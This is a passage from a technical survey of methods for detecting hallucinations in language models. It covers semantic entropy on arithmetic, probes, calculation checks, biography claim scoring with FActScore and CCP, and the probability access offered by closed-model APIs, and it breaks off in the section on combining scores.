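Entailment models also fail on much easier comparisons. Ciosek and colleagues found that errors by the entailment model occasionally caused the original semantic entropy code to put two identical strings in different clusters, whereas a test for equality would always put them in the same one.

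Comparing only final numbers ignores the reasoning. Muhammed and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They judged 137 solutions fully correct and found another 38 with the right final answer but small errors in the working. At least 22% of the solutions with a right answer were flawed. These errors may not matter to someone who needs only the number, but they would matter in a tutoring program that shows students the working.

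### Why studies disagree about semantic entropy

Published results for semantic entropy on arithmetic range from near chance to very good. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B over GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. Yaldiz and colleagues report 0.70 for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Ciosek and colleagues report 0.85 to 0.88 on SVAMP with five samples, depending on the model and the version of semantic entropy.

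The most direct comparison is for Llama-3.2-3B on SVAMP, which two of the studies tested with five samples at a temperature of 1. Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.86 for discrete semantic entropy, while Li and colleagues measured 0.53 for the probability-weighted version. Sampling error on OpenHalDet's small SVAMP test set is roughly 0.12 either way, too little to explain the gap of 0.33.

The set-ups differ in several ways:

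| | Li and colleagues | Yaldiz and colleagues | Ciosek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K, SVAMP | GSM8K | SVAMP |
| Answer format | step-by-step solution with the answer at the end | not reported | probably a few words |
| Text compared | apparently the whole solution | not reported | the whole short answer |
| Entailment model | RoBERTa | not reported | DeBERTa |
| Correctness labels | judge model | judge model | word overlap |

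The answer format is the most likely cause. Li and colleagues told the models to think step by step, and they don't mention extracting the final number when they describe the clustering. Apart from a few listed changes, Ciosek and colleagues followed the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, who asked the models for brief answers.

Their labels also suggest that the answers were very short. They counted an answer as right if its word-overlap F1 with the reference reached 0.5. "Julie should read 42 pages" has an F1 of only 0.33 against the reference "42", and any answer of more than three words would be marked wrong if the reference were a single number. Unless the labels were badly wrong, the models must have written little more than the number, so comparing their answers by entailment is close to comparing numbers.

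The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, another detector in OpenHalDet, scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.79 on SVAMP with Llama-3.1-8B. It used the same five samples and the same entailment model as semantic entropy, so the semantic entropy calculation must have lost information that was present in the samples. SelfCheckGPT checks each sentence for contradictions, so it doesn't penalise a solution for reaching the same answer by a different method.

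The loss could also come from the weights. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its share of the samples' total probability. If they add up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a solution, small differences in length or wording produce very unequal weights. For example, if five samples have log-probabilities of −18, −22, −25, −27 and −30, the first gets 98% of the weight. If all five solutions end in different numbers, the entropy is then 0.10 nats, compared with 1.61 under equal weights. Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they used sums or averages, so this explanation is a conjecture.

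Yaldiz and colleagues don't report the prompt or the text that the detector compared, so their results are harder to interpret. They also tested the directional entailment graph, which records entailment in each direction separately. With Llama, its AUROC was 0.745 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on GSM8K, a much smaller drop than semantic entropy's. Semantic entropy's requirement for entailment in both directions could explain its larger drop, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

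Labeling answers by word overlap may also have raised the highest figures, because it marks correct but wordy answers as wrong, and longer answers tend to vary more between samples.

OpenHalDet stores the sampled solutions, and its prompt instructs models to put their final answer in a marked box. Someone could extract those answers, group equal ones, and recompute the AUROC of semantic entropy without generating new text. If it rose from 0.51 to about 0.8, the way the solutions were compared and weighted would explain most of the conflict. Until this is tested, the 0.51 is poor evidence that semantic entropy fails on arithmetic.

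### Biographies and competition mathematics

Muhammed and colleagues ran the same detectors on biographies and on the AIME solutions. Of the 1,908 sentences in the biographies, 27% are accurate, and 14% of the AIME solutions are fully correct. Most of the detectors, like SelfCheckGPT, compare several sampled responses, and the strongest ones prompt a checking model to make the comparison.

The study measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the detector flags more items. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on how common the target is, and random guessing gets a score equal to the target's share of the data. The table lists several methods' scores, in percent, for identifying the accurate items.

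| Method | Biography sentences | AIME solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27 | 14 |
| Word frequencies | 59 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to judge entailment | 67 | 17 |
| GPT-4o as checker, reasoning first | 75 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as checker | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 as checker, reasoning first | 62 | 58 |

Most methods lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing when tested on mathematics. Muhammed and colleagues attribute this to the subject rather than to particular methods. GPT-3.5 is a clear exception. Its score was 35 points above guessing on biographies and 44 points above on mathematics.

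The comparison also changes the unit that the detectors scored, from single sentences in the biographies to whole solutions in mathematics, because mathematical text is hard to split. Two correct solutions can take different routes, so a checker that has to decide whether one complete solution supports another has the same problem as an entailment model.

The difficulty of the problems also affects detection. If GPT-4o solves a problem in only one of five attempts, its right solution disagrees with the other four. A detector that treats agreement between attempts as a sign of truth will then reject the right solution. The same would happen with a trivia question that the model rarely gets right.

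All the methods scored between 80% and 96% at finding wrong solutions, but guessing would score 86%. The same caution applies to results for process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for this task on human-labelled steps, had an F1 of 0.00 for right solutions and 0.93 for wrong ones, which is what a rule that calls every solution wrong would get.

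All six process reward models seem to have done worse than guessing. Their areas for wrong solutions were between 79% and 83%, if these are again areas under the precision-recall curve. Results consistently below chance suggest that the step scores were combined incorrectly or read the wrong way round, so they are only weak evidence against checking solutions step by step.

### Probes for arithmetic errors

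A probe can look for an error just before the model writes the result. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the result, where most of the model's errors occurred.

One of their probes uses the fact that the model seems to arrange digits in a circle. It projects the hidden state x onto two learned directions, w₁ and w₂, and converts the resulting angle into a digit:

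digit = angle(w₁ · x, w₂ · x) × 10 / 360°

An angle of 252° therefore stands for 7. One probe of this kind predicts the digit the model is about to write, and another predicts the correct digit. The detector flags an error when the two predictions differ, for example when the first is 6 and the second is 7. Several detectors, including this pair, were over 90% accurate on a test set in which half of the model's answers were wrong.

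Probes could read the correct digit with similar accuracy even when the model went on to write a wrong one. A probe might do this by adding the numbers itself, so Sun and colleagues tested whether probes could read the two numbers at an early layer. The probes read them with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit but predicted the sum well only from much later layers. This suggests that the probes rely on computation the model has already done. Sun and colleagues think the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines.

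They then used GSM8K problems that need only addition. The model wrote each step as an equation, and they varied the numbers in the problems to get enough examples. The probes trained on bare sums were still over 80% accurate at detecting wrong steps. When they had the model redo the steps that a probe flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong.

An accuracy of 80% is less useful when errors are rare. If 5% of the steps are wrong and the probe is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect steps, only 17% of the steps it flags are wrong. For an equation that the model has written out, a calculator uses less compute and doesn't make these mistakes.

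A probe could be more useful when a model does a calculation without writing it down. It might also help with models that try several provisional answers during long reasoning, since it could score each answer as it appears. Results for the first digit of sums in a 2-billion-parameter model don't show whether that would work.

### Checking by calculation

A detector can check an arithmetic answer in several ways that don't depend on the model's confidence. The simplest is to recalculate each equation. The detector can also have a model translate the problem into a short program, then run the program and compare its result with the answer. For the problem about Julie's book, the program would compute (120 − (12 + 2 × 12)) / 2 and return 42.

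A third way is to substitute the answer back into the problem. The 36 pages Julie has read and two equal halves of the remainder must add up to 120, so the answer x must satisfy 36 + 2x = 120. The table compares recalculation and substitution on three wrong solutions.

| Error | Working | Recalculating the equations | Substituting into 36 + 2x = 120 | Substituting into an equation with the same misunderstanding |
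|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 120 − 36 = 74, 74 / 2 = 37 | caught | caught, gives 110 | no misunderstanding, so caught |
| Wrong plan (forgets yesterday's pages) | 120 − 24 = 96, 96 / 2 = 48 | missed | caught, gives 132 | missed, 24 + 2 × 48 = 120 |
| Misreading (half of the whole book) | 120 / 2 = 60 | missed | caught, gives 156 | missed, 2 × 60 = 120 |

Recalculation misses the last two errors because the model correctly calculated the wrong quantity. Substitution catches them only if the equation represents the problem correctly. Running code has the same limitation, because a model that left yesterday's pages out of its solution may also leave them out of its program. Having a different model write the equation or program reduces this risk, but both models could misinterpret an ambiguous problem.

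Formal proof checking is the strictest method. A person or a model rewrites the problem and its solution in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. This has no advantage over a calculator for the problem about Julie's book, but it helps with competition problems in which the answer depends on an argument, such as a proof that no smaller number meets the conditions. However, the checker verifies only that the formal statement has been proved. One could easily write a valid proof that (120 − 24) / 2 = 48, which doesn't answer the question about Julie, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

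Recalculating the arithmetic and comparing final numbers across samples work well together because they miss different errors. Recalculation catches a slip that the model repeats in every sample, while comparison can expose a wrong plan that the model uses only some of the time. Neither method catches a misreading of the problem that the model makes every time.

### Problems hard enough to produce errors

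Strong current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so it is a poor test of detectors for those models. The test set has about 1,320 problems, so a model that solves 97% of them makes only about 40 errors, too few to measure AUROC precisely. Mistakes in the reference answers also matter more when there are so few errors. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, about 13 of the 40 apparent errors could be correct answers.

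GPT-4o, by contrast, solved too few of the AIME problems. Newer models solve many more, so a set that was too hard for one model may soon be too easy for another. An evaluator should choose problems that the model under test solves about half the time. Collecting 200 errors then takes about 400 problems, compared with almost 6,700 at an accuracy of 97%. The problems should have numerical answers that a program can check and be new enough that the model can't have memorised the answers. Drawing new numbers for existing problems, as Sun and colleagues did, meets both conditions.

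How the evaluator makes the problems harder will affect which detector performs best. Larger numbers mostly cause slips, which recalculation catches, while problems that need an unusual idea lead to more wrong plans, which recalculation misses. The evaluator should therefore sort a sample of the errors by type and report each detector's results for each type.

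## Detecting false claims in biographies

Scoring the claims in a biography requires splitting the text into claims and, for most detectors, writing questions about each one. Detectors also tend to perform worse on biographies than on short questions. In the TruthTorchLM comparison, no detector had an AUROC above 0.72 on biographies.

### From a biography to scored claims

The biography of Andrew Shue that Yaldiz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split into 25 claims illustrates the procedure, which has six steps:

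1. **Generate the biography.** The prompt is "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue."
2. **Split it into claims.** A language model lists each factual statement separately. For example, a sentence about when and where Shue was born becomes one claim about the date and another about the place.
3. **Make each claim self-contained.** "He" becomes "Andrew Shue", so that the claim makes sense without the rest of the text.
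4. **Write questions that the claim would answer**, such as "Where was Andrew Shue born?"
5. **Score the claim.** The model answers each question several times, and a detector such as semantic entropy measures how well the new answers agree with the claim.
6. **Label the claim** by checking it against a source. Only someone testing a detector needs this step.

Some detectors skip the fourth step and ask the model directly whether the claim is true, or use the probabilities of the words the claim came from.

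Checking some of Shue's claims shows how varied the errors are:

| Claim | Facts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He is a former professional soccer player | He played for the Los Angeles Galaxy | true |
| He was born on January 20, 1967 | He was born on February 20, 1967 | false |
| He was born in South Orange, New Jersey | He was born in Wilmington, Delaware, and grew up in South Orange | false |
| He played for the New York/New Jersey MetroStars in Major League Soccer | His team was the Galaxy | false |
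| An injury forced him to retire in 1994 | The league's first season was in 1996, and he played in it | false |
| He starred in *Mallrats* | He wasn't in the film | false |
| He is married to Amy Robach | They married in 2010 and divorced in 2023 | depends on the date |
| He and Robach have two daughters together | Robach's daughters are from an earlier marriage | false |

The split has minor flaws. It repeats the claim that Shue is a producer and omits the statement that his character in a television series was the main characters' older brother. The *Mallrats* error also produces three false claims: that Shue starred in the film, that he starred alongside Jason Lee, and that he starred alongside Jeremy London. Because Lee and London were in the film, a careless search could appear to support the last two.

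Writing questions is harder than splitting the biography into claims. Suppose the model answers "Where was Andrew Shue born?" with South Orange, Wilmington and Newark. Counting the original claim, South Orange has two votes and the others have one each, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.04 nats out of a possible 1.39. If the question were "In which New Jersey town, home to Seton Hall University, was Andrew Shue born?", the entropy would be 0, because the question gives away the false answer and the model would say South Orange every time. A vague question such as "What is Andrew Shue known for?" causes the opposite mistake. It has several correct answers, so a true claim could get a high entropy.

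### Labels from Wikipedia and web search

FActScore is both a measure of a model's accuracy and a method for labelling claims. Min and colleagues define it as the share of claims in a biography that a chosen source supports, averaged over the biographies the model agrees to write. The score measures precision but not recall. Shue's biography never mentions *Melrose Place*, the series that made him famous, but the omission doesn't lower its score.

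*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, lists its three assumptions: no one would dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The *Mallrats* example shows a problem with weighting claims equally, since one mistake counts three times while the wrong birth date counts once.

The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model decide whether they support a claim. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) compared FActScore's labels with human ones on 100 claims by the model Vicuna-13B. They counted a claim as supported only if both annotators did. FActScore agreed with the human label 77.2% of the time, but about 70% of the claims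 were supported, so labeling every claim as supported would have done almost as well.

FActScore's AUROC against the human labels was 0.72. Together with its 77.2% accuracy, this implies that it caught about 59% of the false claims and accepted about 85% of the true ones. It would have accepted about 72% of all claims, close to the 70% that were true, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. FActScore can therefore estimate a model's overall accuracy well even when many of its individual labels are wrong, but a detector test depends on those individual labels.

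Some disagreements between FActScore and the annotators come from vague claims. The annotators rejected "Sagan was a prolific writer", although Carl Sagan wrote many books, while FActScore accepted it. Other disagreements are plain mistakes. FActScore rejected the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, even though his Wikipedia article says he directed the institute for physics and astrophysics.

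A stronger judge model can do much better. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reason about each claim and mark it as supported, unsupported or unknown. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 98% of 97 English claims and 89% of the claims in each of Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The earlier study by Fadeeva and colleagues used very famous people. If this one did too, GPT-4 may be less accurate on people who appear less in its training data.

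SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes a search query for a claim, reads the results, and searches again if it needs more evidence before giving a verdict. Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When they researched 100 of the disagreements themselves, they agreed with SAFE on 76. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising because the annotators had used Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web.

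### When no source covers a claim

FActScore counts a claim as an error when the source neither supports nor contradicts it, even if the claim is true. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) reused FActScore's human labels in *HalluEntity*. When GPT-4o's labels conflicted with these, they checked the facts through Google and corrected some labels. They also treated claims marked as irrelevant as false, which affected 8.3% of the total. Vashurin and colleagues instead discarded the claims that GPT-4 marked as unknown, at most 8% for any model and language. This avoids doubtful labels, but it may also remove the obscure claims that are hardest for a detector.

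A third option is to label claims that the reference doesn't cover separately from errors that it contradicts, as *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) does using Wikipedia. In one example, a model writes that the footballer Alessandro Del Piero was born on 28 September 1976 in Brescia. The reference article contradicts the date but doesn't mention his birthplace, so the annotators marked the place as unverifiable. He was actually born in Conegliano, so the place is wrong too.

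This distinction affects which detectors appear to work well. Kang and colleagues had the model BLOOMZ-mt write five biographies of each person and used an entailment model to compare them with each other and with Wikipedia. In English, the score for support from the other samples correlated at 0.55 with the score for support from Wikipedia. For unverifiable content, the correlation was only 0.19. Comparing samples is therefore a poor way to find statements that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

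### The FactualBio experiment

To build the FactualBio dataset, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 then split the text into 150 claims. The researchers checked these by hand instead of using automatic labels, and found that 45 were false.

For each claim, a model wrote six questions, with instructions not to reveal facts from the claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times in as few words as possible. The claim's score was the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions. The method used questions because, if GPT-4 simply wrote each sentence again, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. The versions would then differ even if GPT-4 was certain of every fact.

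If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the entropy to its maximum. Without this rule, repeated refusals would look like agreement.

The study compared semantic entropy with two baselines. In the self-check, GPT-4 answered yes or no to whether the claim was likely to be true. In the version of P(True), GPT-4 was shown the newly generated answers and asked ten times whether the original one was true. The score was the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and higher average accuracy after rejection than both baselines. The self-check was at a disadvantage because it had only two possible scores.

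P(True) narrowly overtook semantic entropy once 20% of the claims had been rejected, leaving 120. A perfect detector would by then have removed 30 of the 45 false claims, raising accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. P(True) probably didn't keep its lead at every higher rejection level, since semantic entropy still had a substantially higher average. An operator who wants to reject only the most doubtful claims therefore has some reason to prefer semantic entropy.

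The sample has only 45 false claims, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.84, or wider if claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The method also takes a lot of computation. For Shue's 25 claims, it would need 50 calls to write questions and 450 short answers before comparing their meanings.

### SelfCheckGPT on WikiBio

The original test of *SelfCheckGPT* used GPT-3 passages about people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) reports that annotators labelled the passages' 1,908 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. Merging the two inaccurate groups gives 1,392 false sentences and 516 true ones.

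Muhammed and colleagues list results for three versions of the detector. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, in percent.

| Version | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73 | 27 |
| Word frequencies | 86 | 58 |
| Entailment model | 93 | 66 |
| Prompted Mistral-7B | 91 | 63 |

Even counting words worked fairly well, and 73% of the sentences were false, which makes the 93% score for detecting false sentences less impressive. The task would be harder with a newer model. Only about 11% of the claims lacked support in the biographies that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5.

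False claims seem harder to detect when the detector scores smaller units of text. Kang and colleagues found that entailment-based detectors worked on sentences in widely used languages but did poorly on single facts.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Using token probabilities takes less computation than repeated sampling, but a token can have a low probability for several reasons. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which kind of fact to state next, about how to word it, and about what the fact is, and only the last is a reason to doubt the claim.

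Their detector, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it. For each word, it takes the ten most probable alternatives, including the word that the model wrote. An entailment model puts each alternative into the claim and decides whether the result means the same as the original, contradicts it, or does neither. Then:

CCP of a word = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

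The truth score of a claim is the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

Suppose a model writes "He became a doctor", and for the last word it gave "doctor" a probability of 0.30, "physician" 0.10, "lawyer" 0.10 and "father" 0.40. CCP counts "physician" with "doctor" because they mean the same thing, and leaves out "father" because it begins a different kind of fact. CCP is therefore (0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.80, compared with an ordinary probability of 0.30.

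In one example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a biography credits Madonna with 20 Grammy Awards, far more than she has won. CCP flags the number, while ordinary probability flags a correct claim elsewhere.

Vashurin and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 people in four languages, using GPT-4's labels. The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | English, Mistral-7B | English, Jais-13B | Arabic, Jais-13B | Russian, Vikhr-7B | Chinese, Yi-6B |
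|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Claim probability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

CCP was best or tied for best in every setting, though its lead over the claim's ordinary probability was only 0.03 with Jais in English. Vashurin and colleagues left out sampling methods, including semantic entropy, because a newly generated biography may not mention the claim at all. Farquhar and colleagues avoided that problem by writing questions about the claim, but these results can't show whether that approach would beat CCP.

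CCP adds little computation. For 100 biographies by Mistral-7B, it raised the running time from 18.5 to 20.1 seconds, or to 19.1 with a smaller entailment model that worked equally well. These figures exclude the time spent splitting the text and matching claims to words.

CCP's performance depends on which text the entailment model is given. With Vicuna, using the whole sentence up to the word in question instead of only the words belonging to the claim lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59. The longer context led the entailment model to classify too many alternatives as equivalent. CCP also needs the probabilities of several alternatives. OpenAI's interface returned only five per token for GPT-3.5, and CCP's AUROC there was only 0.58, although it still beat the other detectors.

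### Locating the false words

An operator may want to highlight the exact words that are wrong. HalluEntity has labels for this in 157 ChatGPT biographies. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o group the words into 18,785 short units called entities and label each one using FActScore's claims. They then checked the labels by hand. Entities average 1.6 words, and 15% are hallucinated.

The table gives results with Llama-3-8B from the paper's preprint, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the detector flags. The table gives both at the threshold with the best F1.

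| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR, token weights only | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

At its best threshold, CCP flagged nearly everything. Focus, a method from Tianhang Zhang and colleagues (2023), scores only keywords such as names and nouns, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones that attend to them. It did best with every model family that Yeh and colleagues tried, but most of the entities it flagged as hallucinated were correct.

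Part of Focus's lead may come from ignoring words such as "he" and "on", which are less often labelled as wrong. About 31% of proper nouns and 34% of other nouns were part of a hallucination, compared with 12% of prepositions. Based on these published shares, a rule that flagged every noun, adjective and number would have an AUROC of roughly 0.65, close to SAR's, without measuring uncertainty. A fairer test would compare detectors only on informative words, such as names and dates.

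The set-up also puts probability-based detectors at a disadvantage. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models computed the probabilities from the finished text. Llama-3-8B may give a word a low probability because it would have written something else, not because ChatGPT was uncertain. Vashurin and colleagues criticise the WikiBio test for using a substitute model in this way, and had each model in their benchmark write its own biographies. This may help explain why CCP scored 0.57 here and up to 0.74 in their benchmark, though the models, units and labels also differ.

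*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses entity labels differently, to train probes that score each token.

### Why scores are lower than on short questions

Splitting a biography into claims badly can make the claims vague, incomplete or impossible to trace back to the text. This seems to be a small problem in these studies. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's split for every biography in FactualBio. Fadeeva and colleagues couldn't match about 5% of Vicuna's claims to words in the original text, and left them out.

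Poor questions probably cause more errors. Farquhar and colleagues call writing the questions the main source of errors in their method, but they don't report how many errors it causes. A question that gives away the answer makes a false claim look certain, and one that misses the doubtful detail lowers the claim's average entropy. If only one of six questions targets Shue's birthplace and has an entropy of 1.04, and the other five have an entropy of 0, the claim's average is 0.17. An evaluator could measure the effect of poor questions by rewriting them by hand for a sample of claims and scoring those claims again.

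Uncertainty about which fact comes next causes false alarms on correct claims. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a list of films featuring the actress Taral Hicks. Any of the films could come first, so each title has a low probability even though all are correct. CCP's lead over ordinary probability, between 0.03 and 0.13 in the benchmark, suggests that removing this uncertainty helps. But CCP also removes uncertainty about wording, so the lead doesn't measure either effect alone.

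The same problem affects where detectors make mistakes within a sentence. Only 9% of the first six words were part of a hallucination, compared with 36% of the last six. Token probabilities follow nearly the opposite pattern, which leads to more false alarms at the start of a sentence and more missed errors at the end, where the earlier words have narrowed down what can follow.

One error can lead to another. After Llama wrote that an injury ended Shue's soccer career in 1994, the claim that he then turned to acting followed naturally, but he was already starring in *Melrose Place* when he played for the Galaxy. A detector may rate such a claim as certain because it fits the preceding text. Asking new questions doesn't necessarily help, since Farquhar and colleagues included the earlier text in the prompt.

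The evidence that early errors cause later ones is indirect. Fadeeva and colleagues found that Vicuna's biographies became less accurate as they went on, and that every detector did worse when later sentences were included. But models tend to begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers could correct an early error, have the model continue, and see whether the later errors disappear.

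Noisy labels are the best-measured cause. On the 100 Vicuna claims, replacing human labels with FActScore's lowered CCP's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.74 and the other four detectors' AUROCs by 0.01 to 0.04. If FActScore's mistakes were unrelated to CCP's scores, FActScore's error rates would have lowered CCP's AUROC to about 0.63. The smaller drop suggests that FActScore and CCP tend to be wrong about the same claims, so FActScore's labels count some of CCP's mistakes as correct.

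Human labels aren't always reliable either. One statement in HalluEntity, that the Brazilian footballer Fernandinho joined the Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005, is labeled as hallucinated. The well-known midfielder of that name did join Shakhtar that year, so either the label is wrong or the reference page is about a different Fernandinho.

But better labels alone wouldn't bring scores on biographies up to those on short questions. Even against human labels, the four detectors other than CCP scored only 0.65 to 0.69 on the Vicuna claims. CCP scored 0.78, close to the better results on trivia, but there were so few claims that its 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89.

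## Detecting hallucinations when the model's weights are closed

The detectors an operator can run on a closed-weight model depend on what the provider's interface returns and, for recent models, on the settings of each request.

### What providers return

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, developers can request token probabilities from GPT-5.2 only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", the default. Reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model uses to work on a problem before it replies. At any higher setting, requests for token probabilities fail with an error. Such requests also fail for the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

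The same rule applies to temperature. An operator who turns reasoning on can still ask a question ten times, but can't control how much the answers vary. Results from a sampling detector in this mode are therefore hard to compare with published results, most of which come from a known temperature.

A request can also succeed but return no probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when the request required output in a fixed format, while GPT-4.1 returned probabilities in the same test. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describes a similar failure when a request left out one of two related options. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

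In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) computed scores from token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, so Google's interface evidently returned them. But Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *UQLM* that some wrappers that give many providers a common interface don't pass token probabilities on. For any other model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the GPT-5.6 family that OpenAI's *Changelog* dates to 9 July, the safest check is to send one short question and see whether the reply includes actual probability values.

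Even if a provider returned the probabilities of a reasoning model's final answer, they might not help much. If the model writes 74 instead of 84 in its hidden reasoning and then halves it, it will answer 37 with high confidence, and the user won't see any uncertainty about the 74.

The table shows which detectors each level of access adds.

| What the interface returns | Detectors it adds |
|---|---|
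| Text | verbalised confidence, discrete semantic entropy, eccentricity, SelfCheckGPT, self-detection, cross-examination, judge models, search |
| The probability of each token written | perplexity, MARS, SAR, LARS, probability-weighted semantic entropy |
| The probabilities of several alternatives for each token | P(True), claim-conditioned probability |

P(True) has an advantage here because its score comes from a separate call. An operator could generate an answer from GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, then show the answer to the same model with reasoning off and read the probability of "True". The model would be weaker with reasoning off, so it may miss errors that take reasoning to find.

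### Text, probabilities and judges on four closed models

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the families on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both then worked for CVS Health, which publishes the toolkit they used. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (factual questions), GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic), and CSQA and AI2-ARC (multiple choice). For each question, each model gave one answer to be scored and 15 more at a temperature of 1.

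Five text-only scores, including discrete semantic entropy, were based on the agreement between answers. Two more used token probabilities: the length-normalised probability of the answer and the probability of its least likely token. Three judge models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) also rated each answer from 0 to 100. The last method was a weighted average of the individual scores, with weights tuned on labelled answers.

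The table gives the AUROC of whichever score did best, and names it where it wasn't the tuned combination.

| Dataset | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PopQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 (text similarity) | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SVAMP | 0.88 (semantic entropy) | 0.89 (least likely token) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
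| CSQA | 0.87 (GPT-4o as judge) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.90 | 0.93 (length-normalised) | 0.91 | 0.86 (length-normalised) |

The combination beat the best individual score in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The method of comparison slightly favored the individual scores, because Bouchard and Chauhan tested the combination on answers they had not used for tuning but chose the best individual score after seeing all the results.

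Among the individual scores, a text-only score ranked first in 11 cases, a judge in eight and a probability score in five. This comparison favors text-only scores because it included five of them and only two probability scores. GPT-3.5 also returned no token probabilities, so the probability scores could be computed in only 18 cases.

Sampling works poorly when a model almost always repeats its answer. On the two multiple-choice datasets, Gemini 1.5 Flash's repeated answers matched the original 99% to 100% of the time, and every text-only score had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.56. The length-normalised probability still reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AI2-ARC. Probabilities can show differences in confidence that are barely detectable from 15 samples. A model that gives its chosen option a probability of 0.99 will repeat it in all 15 samples 86% of the time, and one that gives it 0.999 will do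 so 99% of the time.

More samples helped when answers varied. For GPT-4o on CSQA, the text-only scores rose from 0.54–0.57 with one extra sample to 0.75–0.80 with 15.

GPT-4o was the best judge in 19 of the 24 cases and also the most accurate model on all six datasets. GPT-3.5 judged GSM8K answers little better than chance. Bouchard and Chauhan suggest choosing a judge by how well it answers the questions itself.

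The GSM8K figures probably apply only to answers that show no working. GPT-4o got 55% of the problems right, far fewer than when it reasons step by step, and 63% of its samples matched its original answer exactly. Full solutions would almost never match word for word, so the models must have written little more than a number, which sampling detectors can compare easily.

### Calibrating and combining scores

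Suppose an answer has a sampling score of 0.61, a token-probability score of 0.95 and a judge score of 0.80. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.735. This average can be used to rank answers, but it doesn't mean the answer has a 73.5% chance of being right.

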